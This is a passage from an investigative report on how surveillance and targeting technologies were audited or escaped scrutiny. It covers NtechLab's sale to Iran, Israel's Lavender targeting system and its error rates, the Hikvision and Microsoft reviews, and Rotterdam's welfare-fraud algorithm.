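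Nobody had audited FindFace in Iran, because nobody was in a position to demand the contracts. Iranian reporters could not fill that gap. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders ranks Iran 176th of 180 countries and counted 12 journalists in Iranian prisons.

### Why sanctions missed the sale

Foreign governments did examine NtechLab when they imposed sanctions. A sanctions listing resembles an audit in that officials assess a company's conduct against legal criteria and publish their reasons. The EU sanctioned NtechLab on 20 July 2023, almost four years after the company authorised its Iranian partner. The United States did so on 11 December 2024, more than three years after the contract for live cameras.

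Both listings were about Russia, and neither mentions Iran. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) lists NtechLab because it helped to develop Moscow's face recognition system, which police used to detain journalists, opposition activists and men avoiding military service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) cites the Russian government's tracking of peaceful protesters.

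The same US rule listed the Chinese camera maker Uniview for its part in surveillance in China. Holistic Resilience names Uniview among the companies that supplied Iranian military and intelligence bodies, but the rule does not mention those sales either. Officials needed only one good reason to list each company and did not have to trace its other customers.

Listing NtechLab earlier might not have stopped the sale, because the EU and US measures don't forbid a Russian company from selling its own software to an Iranian one. The law firm Willkie's *EU sanctions 18 individuals and 5 entities* (2023) explains that the EU measures freeze a company's assets and bar EU citizens and companies from making funds available to it. The US measure requires a licence to send NtechLab goods or technology under US export control, which officials will normally refuse. These restrictions can make it harder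 for NtechLab to do business, but they came too late to affect licences that never expire.

Sanctions on the Iranian side were no more revealing. The US Treasury sanctioned the telecoms regulator in 2013 for blocking websites, but the public learned of SIAM only when the Ariantel files leaked nine years later.

NtechLab claims 400 major customers in 34 countries. Its publicity would not have helped investigators much, because its website does not list Iran among those countries.

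## What did intelligence officers reveal about Israel's Lavender system?

Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used Lavender, a program for picking out suspected militants among Gaza's residents. The article appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. All six officers had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand involvement in using AI to choose people to kill. Their accounts describe how the software was used, which readers of the leaked Iranian contracts had to infer, but they came without supporting documents.

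The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and soon ran short of approved targets. Ben Daniel's opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the military did not have that many approved targets. A month later the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

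### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars, the Israeli military classed only senior commanders as "human targets", people it could kill at home with civilians nearby. Intelligence officers checked each target's rank, address and phone, and whether the target was at home at that moment. After 7 October, the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. These were tens of thousands of people, most of them junior, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked them. Abraham's *Lavender*, an edited Spanish edition of the investigation, describes how the software took over most of the work of identifying them.

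Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers set a cut-off, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both categories, such as spam and genuine emails. Lavender's developers had examples of only one category, people whom Israeli intelligence already considered militants. Everyone else was unlabelled, because nobody had confirmed that they were civilians. The algorithm looks for patterns that these people share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explains the method this way in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*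 (2026), an interview with him and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law.

Some of this was public before the officers spoke. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that used positive-unlabelled learning "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, suggests what might raise a person's score, including membership of a chat group with a suspected militant and frequent changes of phone or address, which are common in a city under bombardment.

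At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and concluded that 90% of them belonged to Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had flagged people or examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system flagged as many as 37,000 people.

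The sample check was an AI audit in the sense used for the other cases, and the military carried it out on its own system. It measured accuracy, and the military treated the result as a reason to stop checking individual cases.

The one remaining human check was mainly to make sure that the target was male. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name and approved dozens a day. Officers assumed that the two military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son, his brother or a stranger. B. said that phones passed on like this caused most of Lavender's errors. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working 12 hours a day could have approved all 37,000 names in about 17 days.

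### From a name to a bombed house

Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of flagged people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The officers said the military preferred to strike people there, usually at night, because they were easiest to find at home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without asking anyone more senior, because the number of strikes had dropped.

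A separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures to attack. The military had been fairly open about it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

The military attacked junior targets with unguided bombs, which often destroyed the whole house, to save its more expensive bombs. The officers said that before the war the military had accepted no civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking militant. In the first weeks of the war, it accepted up to 20 per militant according to one source, and up to 15 according to another. The limit was much higher for senior commanders. The military approved the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, according to the investigation.

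Applying such limits requires an estimate of how many people are in a house. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking this for each target. In this war, software took the number of people who had lived in the house beforehand and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten.

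That method may give a reasonable total for a district, but it can be badly wrong about a single house, because some families leave together and others take in displaced relatives. If three displaced families of ten had joined the ten residents, the software would still count five people in a house of 40, and the strike would appear well within the limit of 20. One source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

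The target was sometimes absent too. In one case, officers believed a man was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families with children were in the building.

### The error rate

If the 90% figure is right, 10% of the people on a list of 37,000, or 3,700, did not belong to either armed group. The figure comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error, but Abraham does not give the sample's exact size. If intelligence staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the usual 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true error rate would then probably lie between 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged. Nobody has published how many of them the military killed.

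This margin accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, and the cut-off score matters at least as much. B. said that officers were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days when they ran short they attacked people with lower scores. People with lower scores look less like the known militants, so a longer list should contain a larger share of mistakes. The 37,000 figure is for the list at its longest. If the staff drew their sample from a shorter list with a stricter cut-off, 10% is too low an error rate for the full list.

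The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. B. said that when the military used a broader definition, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, who helped Hamas govern but did not endanger soldiers. Another source, who had worked with the data scientists who trained the system, said they had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry as examples of militants. The system would then have learned to flag people who communicate like civil servants.

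If 30 of the 270 people whom the staff judged to be correct matches were police officers or rescue workers, counting them as errors would double the error rate to 20%, or 7,400 people out of 37,000, with no change to the software. Lawyers generally treat both groups as civilians unless they take part in the fighting. There is no public record of how the staff defined a correct match.

Even a perfect list would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths. One officer, A., gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If Lavender made no mistakes, one in 11 people killed in such strikes (about 9%) would be a militant. At 90% accuracy, the share would be about 8%. The decisions to bomb people at home and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths each time mattered far more than the error rate.

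The military also gave up its best means of finding its mistakes. In earlier wars, after the military killed a senior target, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. In this war they skipped that step for junior targets to save time, and often did not know whether the target himself was dead. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

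### The military's reply

The military first issued a broad denial, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", Dawn reported. That is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation a year earlier. A few days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations, according to UPI (2024).

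The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a fuller account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to break international law. Its account differs from the officers' on four main points.

| | Officers interviewed by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence |
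| What a listing means | Officers treated it like an order | It cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | An analyst investigates, an intelligence officer approves, and a commander decides on the strike |
| Civilian harm | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths for any junior target | A separate assessment for every strike |

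The IDF argues that Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides them among civilians, so analysts have to sort through vast amounts of intelligence. A tool that shows them the relevant material should make mistakes less likely. The military told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage".

The argument is reasonable, but the IDF's account mostly describes what its procedures require. It leaves out how many people Lavender listed, how long analysts spent on each one, and what share they rejected. Only the military has those figures, which would settle much of the dispute.

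### Where the two accounts agree

The officers and the military agree on more than the headlines suggested. Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, points out in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a commentary on a legal blog, that both describe software that automatically gathers data on people and a human who formally approves each target. He also notes that the military's reply did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. In his view, the IDF correctly described what the tools were designed for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers described what happened under pressure. The officers told Abraham that Lavender had been an aid until the military approved its lists, which supports this explanation.

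Neither side describes Lavender as a weapon that chooses and kills people by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes it as a decision-support system, which recommends targets to people. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that the technology was a problem, but that how the military used it depended on human decisions.

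The accounts are incompatible on two points, however. The IDF says that it assesses every strike separately and "not categorically", but the officers described one limit on civilian deaths for all junior targets. The IDF also says that analysts independently examine each suggestion, but checking whether someone is male does not amount to that. The officers say their superiors waived the procedures, though it is also possible that the officers are wrong or that their units ignored the procedures.

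Thorough checks would have been possible. A hundred analysts working 12 hours a day and spending an hour on each name would have needed about a month to get through 37,000. The length of the list therefore does not disprove the IDF's account, though the military was in a hurry.

Elliott estimates how long military lawyers had to review each target. The air force announced 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would give each target about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. But those strikes came more than a week before the military approved Lavender's lists, so they are evidence of general haste, not of how officers used Lavender.

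A former military lawyer replied to Elliott in the comments that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, which weakens Elliott's calculation. The lawyer also said that serious analysis should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution, a point that applies to the whole investigation.

### How strong is the evidence?

Abraham's report relies on the testimony of six officers, and he published no internal documents about Lavender. One officer, B., gave two of the most quoted details, the figure of 37,000 and the 20 seconds. The 20 seconds was B.'s own habit and may not have been everyone's. The Guardian's parallel report rests on the same witnesses, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, according to Fortune (2024).

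Several things make the officers' accounts more credible. They described their own part in the killing, which gave them little reason to exaggerate it. Not all of them were hostile to the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source thought verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. Their accounts also differed on details, such as whether the limit was 15 or 20 civilians, which would probably not have happened if they had agreed on a story.

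According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, belonged to 1,340 families, many of whom died together at home. This fits the officers' account of a policy of bombing homes but does not show which tool the army used to choose them.

Human Rights Watch found a more direct clue in May 2024, in data that the military had mistakenly published in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, information on people's movements and a running count of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but it resembles what software would need to estimate the number of civilians in each neighbourhood, as the officers described. The organisation also confirmed that the military had a tool that does what "Where's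 Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical details.

There is strong evidence that Lavender exists, that the military uses machine learning to rate people in Gaza, and that the results contributed to targeting. The evidence that officers barely checked its lists in the first weeks is fairly good, since several people who did the work said so. The exact numbers are much less certain. Abraham also reported that by April 2024 the military had stopped bombing junior militants at home on this scale, partly because of American pressure, so the account does not describe the whole war.

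### What came later

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a leaked classified Israeli intelligence database of named militants. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named militants were about 17% of the dead. This figure matters for judging the war, but it does not test Lavender because it covers deaths from all causes over 19 months and does not show which system, if any, had flagged a person. It also leaves out any fighters whom Israeli intelligence could not name.

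The same newsrooms reported that month that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The documentary NAZA followed in September 2026 with more testimony about targeting. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. They had already published some of the testimony in articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses beyond the first six.

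The directors conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war, a stronger claim than the 2024 article made. Soldiers' calculations of how many people a strike would kill are good evidence that the military expected civilian deaths, but testimony about targeting procedures cannot by itself show whether the military wanted them.

The military called the film's claim that it had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "completely false", and said that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). After viewing the film, it published a longer rebuttal that also addressed Lavender and the value of anonymous witnesses, as the German-Israeli magazine haOlam reported in *Nach Sichtung von „NAZA“* (2026). The Times of Israel's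 *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* (2026) criticised the film for questionable sourcing and a lack of investigative rigour.

At the same time, the military was investigating whether its own people had leaked secrets to the film-makers. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported that the military wanted help from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, and was examining testimony from Unit 8200. The inquiry suggests that the military thought some of the witnesses might be genuine insiders, though it does not prove that their testimony is true. It also shows why they asked for anonymity.

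### The legal review of new weapons

International law does require one kind of audit before a state uses a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews itself and does not have to publish the result. Israel has not joined the protocol, so the article does not bind it as a treaty obligation.

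A state that had joined might still not review a system like Lavender, because its lawyers would first have to decide that the article covers it. Woodcock says that Lavender is "not an attack system" because its results pass through coordination and timing systems before aircraft, artillery or ground troops attack. The IDF describes it as a general-purpose database, which is even less like a weapon. Lawyers who accepted these descriptions would review the bombs but not the system that lists people as targets.

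The word "method" can be read more broadly. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and bombing the home of every man whose score passes a cut-off is arguably one. Woodcock and Rehak argue that the use of Lavender systematically violates the laws of war, though they too rely largely on journalists' reports about it.

A lawyer who reviewed Lavender before the war would have seen analysts examining its suggestions, and could reasonably have approved it. The practice that the officers described began two weeks into the war, when the military decided to adopt Lavender's lists. That decision would have led to a second review only if someone had recognised it as a new method of warfare, even though the software itself may not have changed.

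## Why did reviews commissioned by Hikvision and Microsoft fall short of what leaks showed?

A company that pays for a review of its own business can keep the result to itself, as can a state that reviews its own weapons under Article 36. Hikvision and Microsoft both commissioned reviews after reporters and campaigners linked Hikvision's products to repression in Xinjiang and Microsoft's to the war in Gaza. Both companies announced reassuring results. A leaked recording later showed that Hikvision's reviewer had warned the company about its contracts. Microsoft's reviewers had apparently missed a huge store of Israeli intelligence data on the company's servers.

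### Hikvision's one sentence

Hikvision is the world's largest maker of security cameras, and the Chinese government owns more than 40% of it. In the first half of 2019, the company hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former United Nations war crimes prosecutor and US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, to review five police surveillance projects in Xinjiang worth about $293 million in total. The US government was considering sanctions against Hikvision at the time and imposed them that October.

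Hikvision published one sentence of the findings in April 2021. According to that sentence, Prosper's team at the law firm Arent Fox did not find that Hikvision had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses" or that Hikvision itself had committed abuses knowingly, intentionally or in "willful disregard". IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, repeatedly asked for the full report, but Hikvision declined to comment and Arent Fox did not reply.

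The sentence covers only what Hikvision knew and intended. It leaves open whether police used the projects to commit abuses, and whether Hikvision should have foreseen that. IPVM had found police tenders that made the second question hard to avoid. The Moyu county tender required face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques and six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp. In Pishan county, Hikvision was to spend a year building a system that covered mosques and another camp, then operate it for 20 years.

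### What the reviewer said in Sydney

In March 2023 Prosper gave a talk on human rights to Hikvision's Australian business partners at a conference near Sydney. IPVM obtained a recording and shared it with two news organisations. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs*, Prosper said the review team received at least 15,000 pages of documents and read about 5,000 "line by line".

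The Moyu contract worried the team most because it "identified Uyghurs" as a group to focus on and called for surveillance of religious sites. According to a copy obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official*, the contract put the Uyghur share of the county's population at about 97% and described the county's "strong religious atmosphere". Prosper recalled telling Hikvision, "This is a problem", and "We're not going to absolve the company."

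Prosper also recalled the team telling Hikvision its overall verdict, "We don't think you were responsible," but that its systems had failed and it had missed warning signs. The sentence Hikvision published was an accurate quotation and matches the first part of that verdict, but the company left out the criticism.

The recording is almost certainly genuine, because Hikvision called the talk a "training" in its reply to Axios, and its agenda for the day lists a session with Prosper on human rights compliance. But Prosper was summarising a confidential report for an audience of Hikvision's partners, so the report could be harsher or milder than the talk.

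Two of Prosper's arguments in Hikvision's defence are weak. He argued that the company built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government would use them, but Hikvision's own financial disclosures show that it had agreed to operate the projects for 11 to 21 years. He also argued that Chinese companies had heard about terrorism in Xinjiang but not about foreign complaints of abuse. The Intercept found, however, that Hikvision had acknowledged "numerous reports" of video surveillance in human rights violations when it announced the review. That acknowledgement may have come too late to affect the bids, but most of the operating period was still ahead.

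Before the leak, Hikvision used Prosper's reputation to support the findings. According to notes of a February 2023 meeting with Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Hikvision accepted that some people might doubt research it had paid for, then pointed to Prosper's credentials as an "internationally respected war crimes investigator". At the time, the public had seen only the one favourable sentence.

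The recording had little visible effect on the company. On 28 March 2023, before the recording became public, the US government added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to its trade blacklist. The subsidiaries' names match the locations of the five projects. Hikvision had disclosed those projects in its annual reports for four years, then left them out of its report for 2022.

Hikvision told Axios that it had been improving its human rights compliance since 2018. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* casts some doubt on that claim. In December 2022, a county government on the southern Chinese island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision face recognition able to detect Uyghurs. Hikvision had said five months earlier that it no longer fitted its cameras with such software. The contract shows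 what the county ordered, but Hikvision may not have supplied that feature.

### Microsoft's May 2025 review

After employees complained about reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's AI tools and its cloud computing service, Azure, in Gaza, the company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

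Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. A reader could reasonably conclude that the reviewers had checked what the ministry kept on Microsoft's cloud. The company did not explain until September that it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation, a much larger gap than the two it had listed.

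The May review also seems to have relied on self-reporting. Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says the "no evidence" claim was understood to be based on assurances from Microsoft staff in Israel.

### The recordings on Azure

On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then designed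 a separate area within Azure for the unit's data.

Before moving to Azure, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Azure gave it room for the calls of millions of people, and several sources described a goal of storing "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but they don't show how much of it belonged to the unit. GeekWire reports that the Guardian later put the unit's collection of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate.

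Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the collection for an excuse. Several sources also said the collection had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. The evidence on storage is stronger because it includes documents, whereas the evidence on air strikes is only anonymous testimony.

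Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. It said it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians, "including through the external review it commissioned", so it was now using the May review as evidence that it had not known. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

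### The Covington review

Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, saying its outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

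Microsoft has a good reason for those commitments. If it read a defence ministry's files because of a newspaper story, every hospital and newsroom on Azure would have to worry that Microsoft might read theirs too. But the commitments also mean that neither Microsoft nor Covington could establish what the recordings contained or whether officers had used them to choose targets.

The May reviewers could probably have found the storage without opening any customer files, had they known what to look for, so privacy does not explain why they missed it. Covington's team worked under the same privacy rule and found the evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The documents leaked to the Guardian were also Microsoft's. By August, Microsoft had what it called "additional and precise allegations", which named a military unit and a type of data.

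The story also gave Unit 8200 warning seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, GeekWire reported. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. If the sources are right, most or all of the recordings had already been moved when Microsoft acted.

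The cut-off may also have affected a US criminal case. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reported in October 2026 that it was complicating the prosecution of a man from Gaza accused of joining the 2023 attacks. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using against him.

### Did employees withhold facts?

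Senior executives at Microsoft's headquarters feared that staff in Israel had concealed key details about the work with Unit 8200, according to Guardian sources cited by Arab News. Some wondered whether those employees felt more loyal to their country than to the company. The +972 investigation gives some support to the suspicion of concealment. An intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and added, "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

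In the spring of 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine, among other things, how reliably its Israeli branch had reported to headquarters. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, then left after four years. Several other executives also left. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* says that Haimovich's departure was a direct result of the team's findings. Microsoft has not confirmed this and declined to comment on the report.

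Employees with Israeli security clearances may have deceived Microsoft, or the law may have forbidden them to tell their American managers what they knew. In either case, interviewing them was a poor way to find out what the military was doing. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees clearances outside the United States and to give staff clearer guidance on them, which suggests that it sees a problem in how it has handled them.

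### How the review ended

Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington finished its work after the September announcement and that its findings "remain the same". Microsoft had given the defence ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary mentions no new evidence from the ministry and no restored services.

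Besides the work on clearances, Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic policy reviews as conflicts change, and more guidance for employees. It has also opened an anonymous channel for staff to report misuse of its technology.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a group of shareholders objects that Microsoft has not explained its detailed findings or whether the military used the recordings in choosing targets, and that its promises have no deadlines. They also argue that firing four employees who had protested against the company's work with Israel may deter others from reporting concerns, which would weaken the new channel.

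The shareholders want a public report on whether Microsoft's checks can detect customers' abuses. Just over 26% of votes backed the proposal in 2025, and Microsoft has scheduled another vote for 8 December 2026. Amnesty International (2025) had already called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel, because the cut-off affected only one unit's use of certain services.

### AnyVision

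Covington had reviewed an Israeli surveillance matter for Microsoft before. In June 2019 Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company. That October Solon (2019) reported for NBC News that AnyVision's software was being used to secretly watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank. Microsoft hired a Covington team led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to check whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's principles against mass surveillance. According to Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision*, the team planned to read documents and interview AnyVision employees and others on the ground.

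M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) reported the team's finding that AnyVision's technology had never powered the West Bank mass surveillance programme alleged by NBC News. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision* noted that the reviewers did confirm its use at border-crossing checkpoints. Whether that amounts to mass surveillance depends partly on the definition. The reviewers may well have been right and NBC News wrong, but Microsoft and AnyVision published only a summary, so outsiders could not compare the evidence.

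Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition. It reasoned that a small shareholder has little oversight of a sensitive technology, whereas Microsoft has more control over the use of its own, but the Azure case showed that this control could be limited too.

### Why the reviews fell short

| Review | Main evidence | What the company published | Main weakness |
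|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision, 2019–2020 | Contracts and related documents | One sentence | The company chose what to publish |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Staff interviews and documents | A statement | Reviewers apparently relied on staff assurances |
| Microsoft, August 2025 onwards | Microsoft's business records | A memo and a short summary | Reviewers could not open customer data |
| AnyVision, 2019–2020 | Documents and interviews (as planned) | A summary | Outsiders could not check the evidence |

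In Hikvision's case, a duty to publish the whole report would have helped the public, but better methods would not have, because Prosper's team had already found the troubling contract. Companies have an incentive to resist such a duty, and they often put lawyers in charge of reviews partly because legal advice is usually confidential. Prosper said the review was meant to assess Hikvision's "responsibility and exposure", and Microsoft called both of its 2025 investigations "attorney-directed".

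Payment alone did not decide the results. Covington cleared AnyVision in 2020, but in 2025 it supported part of the Guardian's story, which caused Microsoft, its client both times, some embarrassment. Prosper also criticised Hikvision in private. But in both cases the client decided how much of the work outsiders would see.

The choice of question also mattered. Hikvision's published sentence was about intent, which is hard to prove, so a company can easily deny it. Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, considered whether the company's abuses were continuing. In 2020, before Hikvision published its sentence, the council concluded that the abuses were "ongoing" because Hikvision had committed to operating and maintaining the five projects for years. It recommended that the fund sell its Hikvision shares, and the fund replied that it already had.

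## What did reporters add where welfare-fraud algorithms had already been audited?

Reporters measured how unfairly welfare-fraud algorithms in Rotterdam and Sweden treated some groups, years after public auditors had warned that the software might do so. The algorithms pick out people on benefits for fraud investigations. The auditors published their own findings, whereas Hikvision and Microsoft decided how much of their reviewers' findings the public would see. The reporters obtained their files mainly through public records requests. In Amsterdam, officials opened their own project to reporters. None of the three investigations depended on a leaker, although one file from Rotterdam contained data that the city had not meant to release.

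### How Rotterdam scored people on welfare

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine learning model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, which Braun, Constantaras and colleagues wrote for the non-profit investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how the model worked.

The city started with records of people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The software looked for patterns that separated the two groups and built 500 decision trees from them. Each tree asks up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. The software built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combines a person's numbers from all 500 trees into a risk score between 0 and 1.

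The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships and about 20 measures of language. Some were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. An earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, found that the inputs included mental health history and hobbies.

Braun and colleagues write that the city referred the top 10% for investigation, but also that it selected about 1,000 people a year, or about 3% of 30,000. In some cases, investigators only checked bank statements or proof of address. In others, they visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead the city to cut or end someone's benefits or demand money back.

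"Fraud" was a loose label for what the city was looking for. Recipients must report changes in their living situation or finances, and the city told the reporters it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, before people received too much or too little money. When the city investigated people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21% of cases.

### What Rotterdam's auditors had already found

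In April 2021 the city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The report found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had overall responsibility for them. The city did not check whether an algorithm worked better than the older method it replaced.

The auditors, who used the welfare model as an example, concluded that people called in for a new investigation could not see what part the algorithm had played. They also warned that the results could be biased, partly because the model used low literacy, which can stand in for a migrant background and so let a model sort people by origin without any field for origin. They found that the city had not done enough to prevent such bias.

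The main Dutch newspapers and the public broadcaster covered the audit, and two members of parliament had put questions to the government by the next day (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2021). That week, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council, asking it to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

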